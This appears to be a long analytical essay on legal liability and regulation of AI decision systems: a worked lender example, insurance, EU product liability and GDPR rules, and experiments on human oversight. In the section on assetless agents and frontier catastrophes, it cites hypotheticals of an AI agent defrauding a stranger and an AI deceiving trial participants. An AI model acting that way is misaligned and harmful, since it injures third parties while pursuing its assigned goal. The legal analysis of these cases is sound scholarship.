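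Process triggers do not depend on anyone noticing harm, but somebody still has to notice when a company breaks the rules. New York City's Local Law 144 shows how easily violations can go unnoticed. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary and notify candidates. These duties apply even if nobody has lost a job because of the software.

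Few employers appear to have published such audits. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found them for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The other 98% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not hire in the city, and the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement. But each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test, and a rejected candidate cannot see how much weight the tool had.

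In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the responsible agency relied on complaints. When the auditors called the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached that agency. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

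The city had passed a law with a process trigger but enforced it as if it had a harm trigger, by waiting for complaints. A candidate is even less likely to report a missing audit than a wrongful rejection, because the missing audit does her no harm that she can see. She would drop out at the first or second step of the detection chain.

A regulator doesn't have to wait for complaints under either trigger. HHS OIG used only 250 randomly chosen files to estimate how often large insurers wrongly denied care, and an inspector could sample a lender's refusals in the same way. Process breaches are often easier to check, because an inspector can see whether an audit exists without deciding whether a candidate deserved the job. But the inspector needs accurate records to find out whether an employee really considered a file, and records are harder to rely on if an AI system wrote them. The New York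 agency has since agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

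## When those responsible cannot pay

A lender with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes could not compensate every borrower harmed by a mistake, even if they all complained and won. As in Shavell's model, it would ignore any harm beyond its own assets. This problem affects small lenders that use powerful software, AI agents that own nothing, and large developers whose systems could cause a catastrophe, but the remedies differ.

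### A fault in 50,000 decisions

The lender's software makes 1,050 errors in an ordinary year, which cost applicants €3.15 million. If the lender has €5 million in assets, it can pay the full amount. But suppose a faulty update makes the software misread the income of every applicant in the risky half, and all 50,000 of those decisions are wrong. This is a *correlated error*, a mistake that recurs across many decisions because they share one system. At €3,000 per decision, the error causes €150 million in harm. The lender can lose only €5 million, so it counts about 3% of the harm when it decides how careful to be.

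Suppose the chance of this failure is 1% a year. The expected harm is then €1.5 million a year, but the lender expects to lose only €50,000. Having staff fully check 100 random decisions a week, at €20 each, would cost €104,000 a year. The staff would soon notice that about half the decisions were wrong. If the lender stopped the software after a week, the harm would be about €2.9 million instead of €150 million. The checks would therefore reduce expected harm by 14 times their cost. But they would reduce the lender's own expected loss by only about €21,000 a year, so it would not make them just to avoid liability.

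Making claims easier to bring doesn't help, because the lender runs out of money once about 1,700 borrowers have won. The lender loses €5 million whether 10% of the 50,000 borrowers succeed and get €1,000 each, or half succeed and get €200 each.

A right to review works better than liability when the lender's funds are limited. Redoing all 50,000 decisions would cost €1 million, which the lender can afford, though borrowers would still suffer from the delay. But a 1% chance each year of having to pay €1 million would not persuade the lender to make the weekly checks either.

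This case favours a process trigger, such as a legal requirement to make the checks. A lender that skips them breaks the rule every year, whether or not the software fails, so a regulator can deter it with a fine it can pay. If inspectors catch one offender in five, a €600,000 fine costs a lender that skips the checks an average of €120,000 a year, which is more than the checks cost. A fine imposed only when the software failed would be subject to the same €5 million limit as damages.

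Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the simple model leaves out future profits, which a bankrupt lender would lose along with its current assets. Limited assets can even encourage some precautions, because a firm close to bankruptcy pays for them partly with money that would otherwise go to its victims. But that effect matters little for rare disasters, and Trout cites strong evidence from environmental damage that firms that can't pay for harm take less care.

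### AI agents with no assets

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, has no money. If the law treated it as a person and made it alone responsible for the harm it caused, its victims would get no compensation.

Kovač (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, argues against creating a new electronic legal personality for AI and would keep it within existing legal categories. Kovač is also concerned that if an AI develops in ways its designers did not intend, the people and companies behind it may be unable to pay for the harm, and liability would then neither deter carelessness nor compensate victims. Kovač concludes that the main question is how to design efficient safety regulation in advance.

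Giving AI agents legal personality could make the payment problem worse. A company could let its agent sign contracts and bear the liability while the company keeps the profits. A legislature could prevent this by requiring each agent to have a fund or an insurance policy, but the company would have to pay for that, so it would be simpler to hold the company liable. California has already barred defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously.

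Even a rich company behind an AI agent may not have to pay. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, imagines an agent that is told to keep an online business profitable and defrauds a stranger to do so. American negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial losses, so the stranger might have no claim against a careless developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the developer's duty of care to acts that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them.

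With that change, a harm trigger could work for agents if a solvent company is responsible for them. If the company can't pay either, or victims can't find it, the law has to control who may run the agent in the first place.

### Catastrophes no developer could pay for

The largest AI developers could pay for most accidents, but not for every disaster their most capable models might cause, such as an attack by terrorists whom a model helped to build a biological weapon. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, May 2024) gives tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries, an "important, albeit subsidiary" role in controlling such risks. Its authors value tort law because it already applies, can adapt to new technology case by case, and gives companies a reason to do more than regulations require. But it can't deter harms that exceed everything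 a company is worth. Victims may also struggle to prove which system harmed them, cases can take years, and judges sometimes limit liability because the total would be enormous. If they had to choose, the authors would probably prefer regulation.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for others without paying for them. Damages for some harms would be too large to collect, so he would make developers pay for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would be $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Weil would add this amount as punitive damages, or $20 million for each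 victim.

These punitive damages combine the two triggers, because a harm starts the case but the amount depends on the risk the developer took. American courts would currently resist them, because they usually require malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award punitive damages at a high multiple of ordinary damages. Here the multiple would be 200. A jury would also struggle to tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.02% risk, although the difference would change the award from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil answers that regulators need similar estimates to decide how strict to be, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed.

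A more serious difficulty is that there may be too few near misses. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil considers how much a developer would have to pay for each near miss to cover a $1 trillion catastrophe. The amount would be $1 billion if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but $100 billion if there were only ten. A developer without $100 billion would be unable to pay for the near miss, just as it would be unable to pay for the catastrophe.

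Weil also favours strict liability, while Ramakrishnan defends negligence, partly because developers can go bankrupt. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. A disaster would do $1 trillion of damage with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Negligence gives it a reason, because a jury might decide that choosing the safer release was careful enough and that the developer owed nothing.

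Another of Ramakrishnan's examples can test how strong that incentive is. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose from three safety programmes. The last column is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the $5 billion the developer could lose.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
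| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. The basic programme costs it $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes. This is true of the advanced programme if courts accept it as reasonable care, because the developer then spends $50 million and owes no damages. But if courts insist on the comprehensive programme, complying costs $200 million and the basic programme still costs only $60 million in total, so a developer that cared only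 about money would choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

Weil objects to negligence liability because courts rarely ask whether someone should have engaged in an activity at all. If he hits a pedestrian with his SUV, Weil writes, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car. A developer that took all the usual precautions might therefore owe nothing for releasing a model that nobody knew how to make safe. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find a company negligent for selling a product at all, as when it markets a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

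After a disaster, a developer awaiting a judgment it can't pay may also take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan suggests making directors personally liable for some catastrophes if their company had not hired independent experts to investigate the risk. But he doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and thinks regulation before harm occurs is urgent. In September 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

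Weil also accepts that society may need to require advance approval, as it does for new drugs, if near misses prove unlikely. Both authors therefore allow for oversight triggered by the decision process where a catastrophe could come without warning.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can restore the incentive that bankruptcy removes. If the lender had to insure against the €150 million failure, an insurer would need to charge about €1.5 million a year to break even. With the weekly checks in place, the expected loss would fall to about €29,000, and the premium could fall with it. The lender would then save almost €1.5 million by spending €104,000. But if the insurer can't tell whether the lender runs the checks, and so charges the same either way, insurance makes the problem worse, because the lender no longer risks even its own €5 million.

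The law has to make this insurance compulsory, because a firm that could never pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. Weil would require developers to have either a policy or enough capital of their own before deploying a model, and to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. This requirement has a process trigger, even though the insurer pays only after harm.

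Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, examined when insurers reduce harm. They reduce it most when they cover a few large firms against very large losses, because they can't rely on learning from accidents as they happen. Specialist insurers reduce harm more than general ones, especially if they are mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders. An insurer with little competition also has more reason to pay for safety research, because rivals can't use the results to undercut it.

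Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether insurance reduces harm. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the American government did, and one study found that drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Judson Boomhower concluded from a study of drilling that compulsory insurance can reduce environmental damage. But some insurers have mainly taught employers how to avoid being sued, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hid damaging information. For this reason Trout prefers clear, strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is weaker if an insurer with enough money charges more for the riskier release.

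Trout was surprised to find that inability to pay was not the main problem in frontier AI. Competition, neglected safety research and overconfidence seemed more important. The largest technology companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, but many startups could not. Trout assessed the startups in mid-2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year and growing fast, so their ability to pay may have changed since. Harm could also far exceed $20 billion. Weil's $1 trillion catastrophe would exceed the net assets of even the largest technology companies.

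Trout recommends requiring a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes. A developer could not use its own insurance company. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer that much cover, so developers would have to form a mutual, or the government would have to make insurers share the risk. Trout expects much less from a broad requirement that also applied to businesses using AI, such as the lender, because insurers put little effort into each small customer. An insurer could still make a simple precaution a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do when they require a second proof of identity at login. For the lender, that could be the weekly checks.

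### Insurers' AI exclusions

Some insurers now exclude AI risks, but practice varies. In 2025, brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by then, according to Trout. Few policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard forms that exclude generative AI from general liability cover (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). By July, insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk more widely (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

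Most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September (Rosanes (2026), *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and wants a more nuanced approach (Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In December, Lyons expected disputes over the new exclusions (Lyons (2026), *Arising Out of AI?*).

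These forms may not affect the lender much, because a credit-scoring model need not be generative AI and general liability policies mainly cover injuries and property damage. If insurers also excluded AI from the policies that cover professional mistakes, a lender with enough assets to pay for its errors would have more reason to prevent them, since it would bear the whole loss. A lender without those assets would take little more care than before, and its victims would lose the insurance money.

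### Losses too small to sue over

Ordinary mistakes create the reverse of the judgment-proof problem. The lender can afford to pay for its usual 1,050 errors, but no borrower will sue alone over a €3,000 loan if the lawsuit costs €4,000. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that harm spread over many victims is hard to litigate. Few people use even free appeals, but a right to review after a refusal at least lets them seek a new decision without hiring a lawyer. A harm trigger therefore suits these cases, provided the remedy doesn't depend on a lawsuit.

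Since the lender has the money, a regulator could also charge it for the harm without waiting for victims to file claims. Checking a random sample of 2,000 decisions would cost €40,000 and find about 21 errors, enough to roughly estimate the yearly total. If the lender had to pay €3,000 for each estimated error, it would have a reason to check its risky decisions even if no borrower complained.

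## Who knows how risky the decision process is

A regulator that charges a lender for its expected errors first has to estimate how many it will make, and the lender usually knows more about that than any outsider. Shavell saw this kind of knowledge as a reason to favour liability. But a borrower who sues may have to prove what went wrong inside software she can't see. If she can't, the lender pays nothing, and liability gives it no reason to use what it knows to prevent errors.

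### What each party can see

Suppose the lender bought its software from a developer. Without any legal duty to share information, the parties would typically know the following.

| | Error rates | Inputs | Reasons for one decision | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Results of its own tests | Its training data, but not the applicants' files | Can examine the model, but may find only an approximate reason | Only what lenders report back |
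| Lender (deployer) | Defaults on loans it made, but not wrong refusals | What each file says | The score, and any reasons the software supplies | Whether approved borrowers repay |
| Regulator | Only what it finds by inspecting | Only what it asks for | Only what it asks for | Complaints and reports |
| Borrower | Nothing | Her true circumstances, but not what the file says | Nothing | What the refusal cost her |

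Some mistakes can be found only if two parties compare what they know. The borrower knows she has never defaulted, and the lender knows her file records a default, but neither can tell alone that the software has confused her with her namesake.

Error rates have a similar problem. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that cover accuracy and foreseeable risks. This duty has a process trigger, since it applies before the software makes any decisions. Suppose the developer tested the software on a group in which a fifth of applicants were risky. If the software made errors on 2% of risky applicants and 0.1% of safe ones, the developer would truthfully report an error rate of 0.48%. Half of the lender's applicants are risky, so its actual error rate is 1.05%, more than twice the reported rate. The developer doesn't know who applies to this lender,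 and the lender may not know what mix of applicants the developer used in its test.

Each may also assume the other is dealing with the problem. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) cites research by Widder and Nafus, who found that developers at each stage of the AI supply chain often thought fairness was important but someone else's responsibility.

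### The robot and the stroller

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) uses an invented accident to show what a victim would have to prove. The paper predates the EU's revision of its product liability rules. In the example, robots clean a pedestrian street while an employee monitors several of them from a control centre. Someone parks a colourful stroller in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern and turns to look in a shop window. A robot drives into the stroller, damaging it and slightly injuring the baby.

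To win a claim based on fault, the family must show that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. In a product liability claim, they must show instead that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Either way, they need to know what happened inside the robot.

The vision software may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner. Vandals may have put stickers on the banner to confuse the software, or somebody may have jammed the sensors or hacked the controls. Even if the vision software was at fault, several parties could be responsible. Its supplier might have released an update that made the robot ignore obstacles it was less sure about, because earlier versions had left too many areas uncleaned. The supplier might have been slow to fix a known flaw, or the operator slow to install the fix. The employee in the control centre might also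 have missed the danger.

An expert would need the robot's logs, which often only the manufacturer has. If the logs list the objects the robot detected and the stroller isn't on the list, the expert can show that the robot failed to detect it. Normal-looking raw sensor data would suggest that nobody had jammed the sensors. The expert could then connect the failed detection to the robot's decision to keep moving.

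That might be enough for an initial case, but it would not rule out other causes, such as the stroller rolling into the robot's path because its brake was off. The manufacturer might also show that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light. In a second example, about a delivery drone, a single model might turn sensor data directly into movements, leaving no list of detected objects to check.

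All this assumes that the manufacturer cooperates and that the family can pay for the expert.

### Disclosure and presumptions of defect

The European Parliament and Council's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), would make the family's case much easier. The family would still bear the burden of proof, but the court could help in two ways.

First, if they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also make the manufacturer present that evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is sensor logs. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

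Second, the court also presumes a defect if the robot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Driving into a parked stroller arguably counts as an obvious malfunction. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

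The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with video of the stroller rolling into the robot. But if the robot was defective, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes by pointing out that vandals or a careless operator also contributed.

A high failure rate across a group of products can sometimes replace proof that an individual product is faulty. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective, without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. By the same reasoning, the whole fleet's collision record might help the family more than one robot's logs. A court might hesitate, though, to treat a street-cleaning robot like a device that keeps someone alive.

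Under the directive, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a manufacturer gains nothing by choosing not to look. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report a proposal to exclude this defence for systems that keep learning after they are sold, because victims would struggle to prove that a defect existed when the system left the developer.

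A court can use the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions only when someone claims compensation for damage, so they are triggered by harm. They don't help a borrower whose only loss is financial, because the directive doesn't cover that kind of loss.

### The right to an explanation

The GDPR offers the borrower more, and the decision process triggers its right to information. Anyone subject to a significant, solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", even if the decision went in their favour. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading ruling on what that phrase means.

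A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment, but the agency claimed that this was a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it had sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

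In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already told CK enough. She went to court again, and an expert said the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges that produced those values. The expert also said it should provide scores calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

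The EU Court instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

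That would work well for the borrower with the namesake. If the lender told her that the software would have approved her without the default on her file, she would see the mistake immediately. It would work less well if the model had given too much weight to her short employment history. She would learn that a longer history would have helped, but not that most people with short histories repay their loans. She would need error rates to learn that, and the ruling does not require companies to disclose them.

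If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket rule. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts can also protect trade secrets during a case, but secrecy is not an automatic reason to withhold evidence. Both laws therefore let an authority or a judge check a claim of secrecy that the affected person could not check.

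CK's case also shows how long it can take to get information. The EU Court ruled more than five years after she first won in Austria, and her case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

American credit law uses a harm trigger, requiring lenders to give reasons after they refuse an applicant. According to O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but need not say exactly how each one affected the result. Lenders may, for example, name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned that lenders could not use the complexity of their technology as an excuse, and that explanations based on approximate models might not be accurate enough. The CFPB had been more accommodating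 under the previous administration, so lenders can't assume that its position will last.

Douglas would go further and limit fully automated decisions to models simple enough for people to trace. This would be a process rule about what the lender can know. It might lead to more errors, because complex models are often more accurate.

### What the regulator doesn't know

A process rule can avoid the problem of proving what caused an injury. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) includes this among the main arguments for regulating AI before it causes harm. But whoever writes the rule needs some idea of which process leads to better decisions.

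Measuring how risky a decision process is can be expensive. Suppose the lender's software gets 1.05% of decisions wrong and its staff would get 1.5% wrong, but the regulator knows neither figure. If it checks 2,000 decisions by the software and 2,000 by the staff, at a total cost of €80,000, it can expect to find about 21 errors by the software and 30 by the staff. Even if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Checking 20,000 decisions by each would make the difference clear, but would cost €800,000. The regulator would also have to know which decisions were wrong, and nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

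Idaho's legislature faced a similar problem in 2019. According to O'Shaughnessy, a bill would have banned tools for assessing people awaiting trial unless the tools were "free from bias". A computer science professor told lawmakers that definitions of fairness conflict, and another witness asked who would assess the tools and pay for the work. The final law dropped the ban. Instead, it opened the data and documents behind the tools to public inspection and stopped developers from withholding them as trade secrets. This left researchers and defence lawyers, rather than the legislature, to find out which tools were fair.

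A regulator can also keep the information to itself. Colorado's insurance regulator receives confidential explanations of how insurers use outside data in their models, so the public depends on the regulator to spot unfair discrimination. O'Shaughnessy doubts that it has the resources to do this from technical details, because its relatively small staff oversees hundreds of insurers.

The AI Act leaves similar gaps. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues point out that the Act sorts systems into four risk categories without a clear method for assessing the risk. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) notes that developers are largely left to decide how to trade one risk against another, such as a less accurate credit score against a more discriminatory one.

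This helps explain the appeal of requiring a human to decide. A legislature can write the rule in one sentence without knowing anything about the software, and an inspector can check compliance by looking for an employee's name in the records. The rule uses a person's involvement, which is easy to see, as a proxy for the quality of the decision, which is hard to measure. If the staff made more mistakes than the software, as in the example above, a full switch to human decisions would raise the lender's errors from 1,050 to 1,500 a year, and the inspector would still find that the lender had followed the rule.

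A more demanding process rule can require the lender to investigate its own software. American guidance for banks recommends documentation, testing and "effective challenge", which means that independent, knowledgeable people question a model and have enough influence to change it. O'Shaughnessy notes that a regulator can supervise this process without fully understanding the models, and that this may work best when the regulator's aims match the industry's. A bank loses money if its model underestimates defaults, so it has good reason to look for that error. It usually loses much less by refusing someone who would have repaid, so it has less reason to look for mistaken refusals.

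### Justification before use

In *From Transparency to Justification*, the law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) proposed instead that the law should presume high-risk models unlawful until their developers justify them. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) developed this into a licensing system. Before selling a high-risk system, a developer would have to show a public authority that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. The authority would decide whether to license it, and the public could see the justification or a summary.

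Under this system, a borrower would not have to prove a defect before anyone examined the software. The regulator would still need enough expertise to judge the developer's evidence, but would not have to gather all of it. The proposal would apply first to the largest companies, and gives systems that affect more than a million people as an example. Our lender makes only 100,000 decisions a year, but software sold to many lenders could easily affect a million people. Licence fees could help pay for the regulator's work.

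A licence could also depend on what the AI is used for. Researchers found that small tremors in people's mouse movements might help identify Parkinson's disease. Malgieri and Pasquale would let healthcare providers use such predictions for early diagnosis, but would not let companies use them to discriminate against the people identified.

They also argue that waiting can leave a regulator with no good options. They think Italy's data protection authority was right to block the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, even though this distressed some users who had come to depend on it, but that a check before release could have avoided the dilemma.

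Some existing requirements come close to this idea. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) describes a toolkit in which developers must justify building a system at all before they define its intended use. Under the AI Act, certain deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that this duty covers credit scoring but excludes many employment systems with similar implications for equality. The duty is weaker than Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, however, because a lender does not need a licence based on its assessment.

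One objection is that nobody is yet equipped to judge the justifications. Veale and Borgesius raised it about the standards bodies that help implement the AI Act, because those bodies have little experience with civil rights. Malgieri and Pasquale accept that these bodies would need investment and more powers, but would let existing institutions adapt to the job until better ones exist.

The objection that some risks appear only in use is harder to answer. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that a system can behave unpredictably in situations its training data hardly covered, even if it never changes. If it continues to learn, its risks can also change after approval. One of Malgieri and Pasquale's own examples is KataGo, a program once thought to be better than any human at Go, which lost to a fairly simple trick. The day before that loss, an honest developer could have justified its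 claims about KataGo's ability.

The paper therefore proposes using the justification to reconsider the risks periodically. How much this helps depends on how often it happens. If the regulator reviewed the lender's licence once a year, a faulty update could cause applicants' incomes to be misread for months. Staff who checked 100 random decisions a week would notice the error within days.

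## What a human decision-maker adds

An employee who checks 100 random decisions a week will soon notice if a lender's software starts misreading everyone's income. It is harder to spot an occasional mistake in software that otherwise works well, but process triggers usually rely on a person to do this for every decision, or for every one that somebody contests.

### Experiments on human oversight

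*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green's review of the research, concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them. Some trust the software too much. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Others override the software and make worse decisions. American judges often override risk scores that recommend releasing a defendant, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In one exception, staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

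Green also concluded that if reviewers can't catch mistakes, a rule that requires reviewers makes a bad algorithm look safe to adopt. The rule also moves the blame for errors from the managers who chose the algorithm to the employees who work with it.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since tested oversight on people who make such decisions for a living, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). An earlier group of 528 had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

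About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory "generic" AI as readily as the fair one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that professionals favoured women when they had no AI, showed no gender bias with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, and the professionals' own preferences influenced their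 choices as much with either AI as without one.

Participants with the AI also didn't simply follow it. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Because they so often went against it, they earned no more than the group without AI.

The task was artificial, and it didn't include mistakes that a reviewer could check against a document, such as a default by someone else with the same name. Its results are better evidence about judgment calls, where a reviewer has little more than her own impression to weigh against the software's grade.

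Other studies have measured *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other information contradicts it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the general public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems because the AI failed to flag them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. A loan officer may also correct fewer mistakes if she can agree with the software in one click but has to write a justification to disagree.

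Professionals may be less prone to automation bias when they do work they know. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks similar to their own work.

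Frequent overrides are not a sign of good review. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges in one trial followed a pretrial risk score 70% of the time. In another study, some judges did better than the algorithm. Additional information helped researchers predict those judges' decisions but not the decisions of judges who did worse, which suggests that the better judges used it well. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study of 15 service firms in which more exceptions to a hiring test were associated with worse hires on average. This doesn't prove that the exceptions caused the worse hires, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers mostly overrode the test for good reasons.

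### What helps reviewers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight "meaningful" only if it actively improves the quality of decisions. A legislature can't mandate that improvement, but it can require conditions that make it more likely.

Reviewers need time, but time alone isn't enough. In the safe half of the lender's applications, one decision in 1,000 is wrong. An employee who spent 40 minutes on each file would come across a wrong decision about once every five months, and few people would stay alert that long.

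She also needs evidence that doesn't come from the software. If she has only the score and the data behind it, she will see a default in the borrower's file and the refusal will look right. A date of birth from a second source could reveal the mix-up in seconds. An explanation of the software's reasoning would help less, because it would only show that the default lowered the score. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

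Reviewers also need real authority to change the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the software should not harm the careers of employees whose managers count how many cases they finish. It also recommends training reviewers on cases where the software was wrong. The lender could also slip such cases into the ordinary queue, which would help keep reviewers alert and show how many errors they catch.

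Reviewers who can override an AI without guidance on when to do so can introduce their own bias. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals asked for clearer advice on when to override an AI, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that somebody review the overrides, and that organisations test decisions for bias after people have intervened, instead of testing only the AI.

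These measures may still fail because, according to Green, automation bias can survive training and explicit instructions to check the system. Green would therefore require government agencies to produce evidence that their reviewers improve decisions. An agency would have to publish its case for using an algorithm and win public approval before adopting it. Malgieri and Pasquale also propose requiring justification before use, but Green's proposal would test the human reviewers as well.

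### How good a reviewer has to be

The earlier costings for the lender assumed that a full check catches every error. Let *e* be reviewer effectiveness, the share of wrong AI decisions that a human checker catches and corrects. Checking all 100,000 decisions costs €2 million and leaves a share 1 − e of the €3.15 million in errors. The total cost per year, in millions of euros, is then

2 + 3.15(1 − e)

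The table compares this with checking only the risky half. Without any checks, the total is €3.15 million.

| Errors caught (e) | Total cost, all decisions checked | Total cost, risky half checked |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | €4.36 million | €3.40 million |
| 50% | €3.575 million | €2.65 million |
| 75% | €2.79 million | €1.90 million |
| 100% | €2.00 million | €1.15 million |

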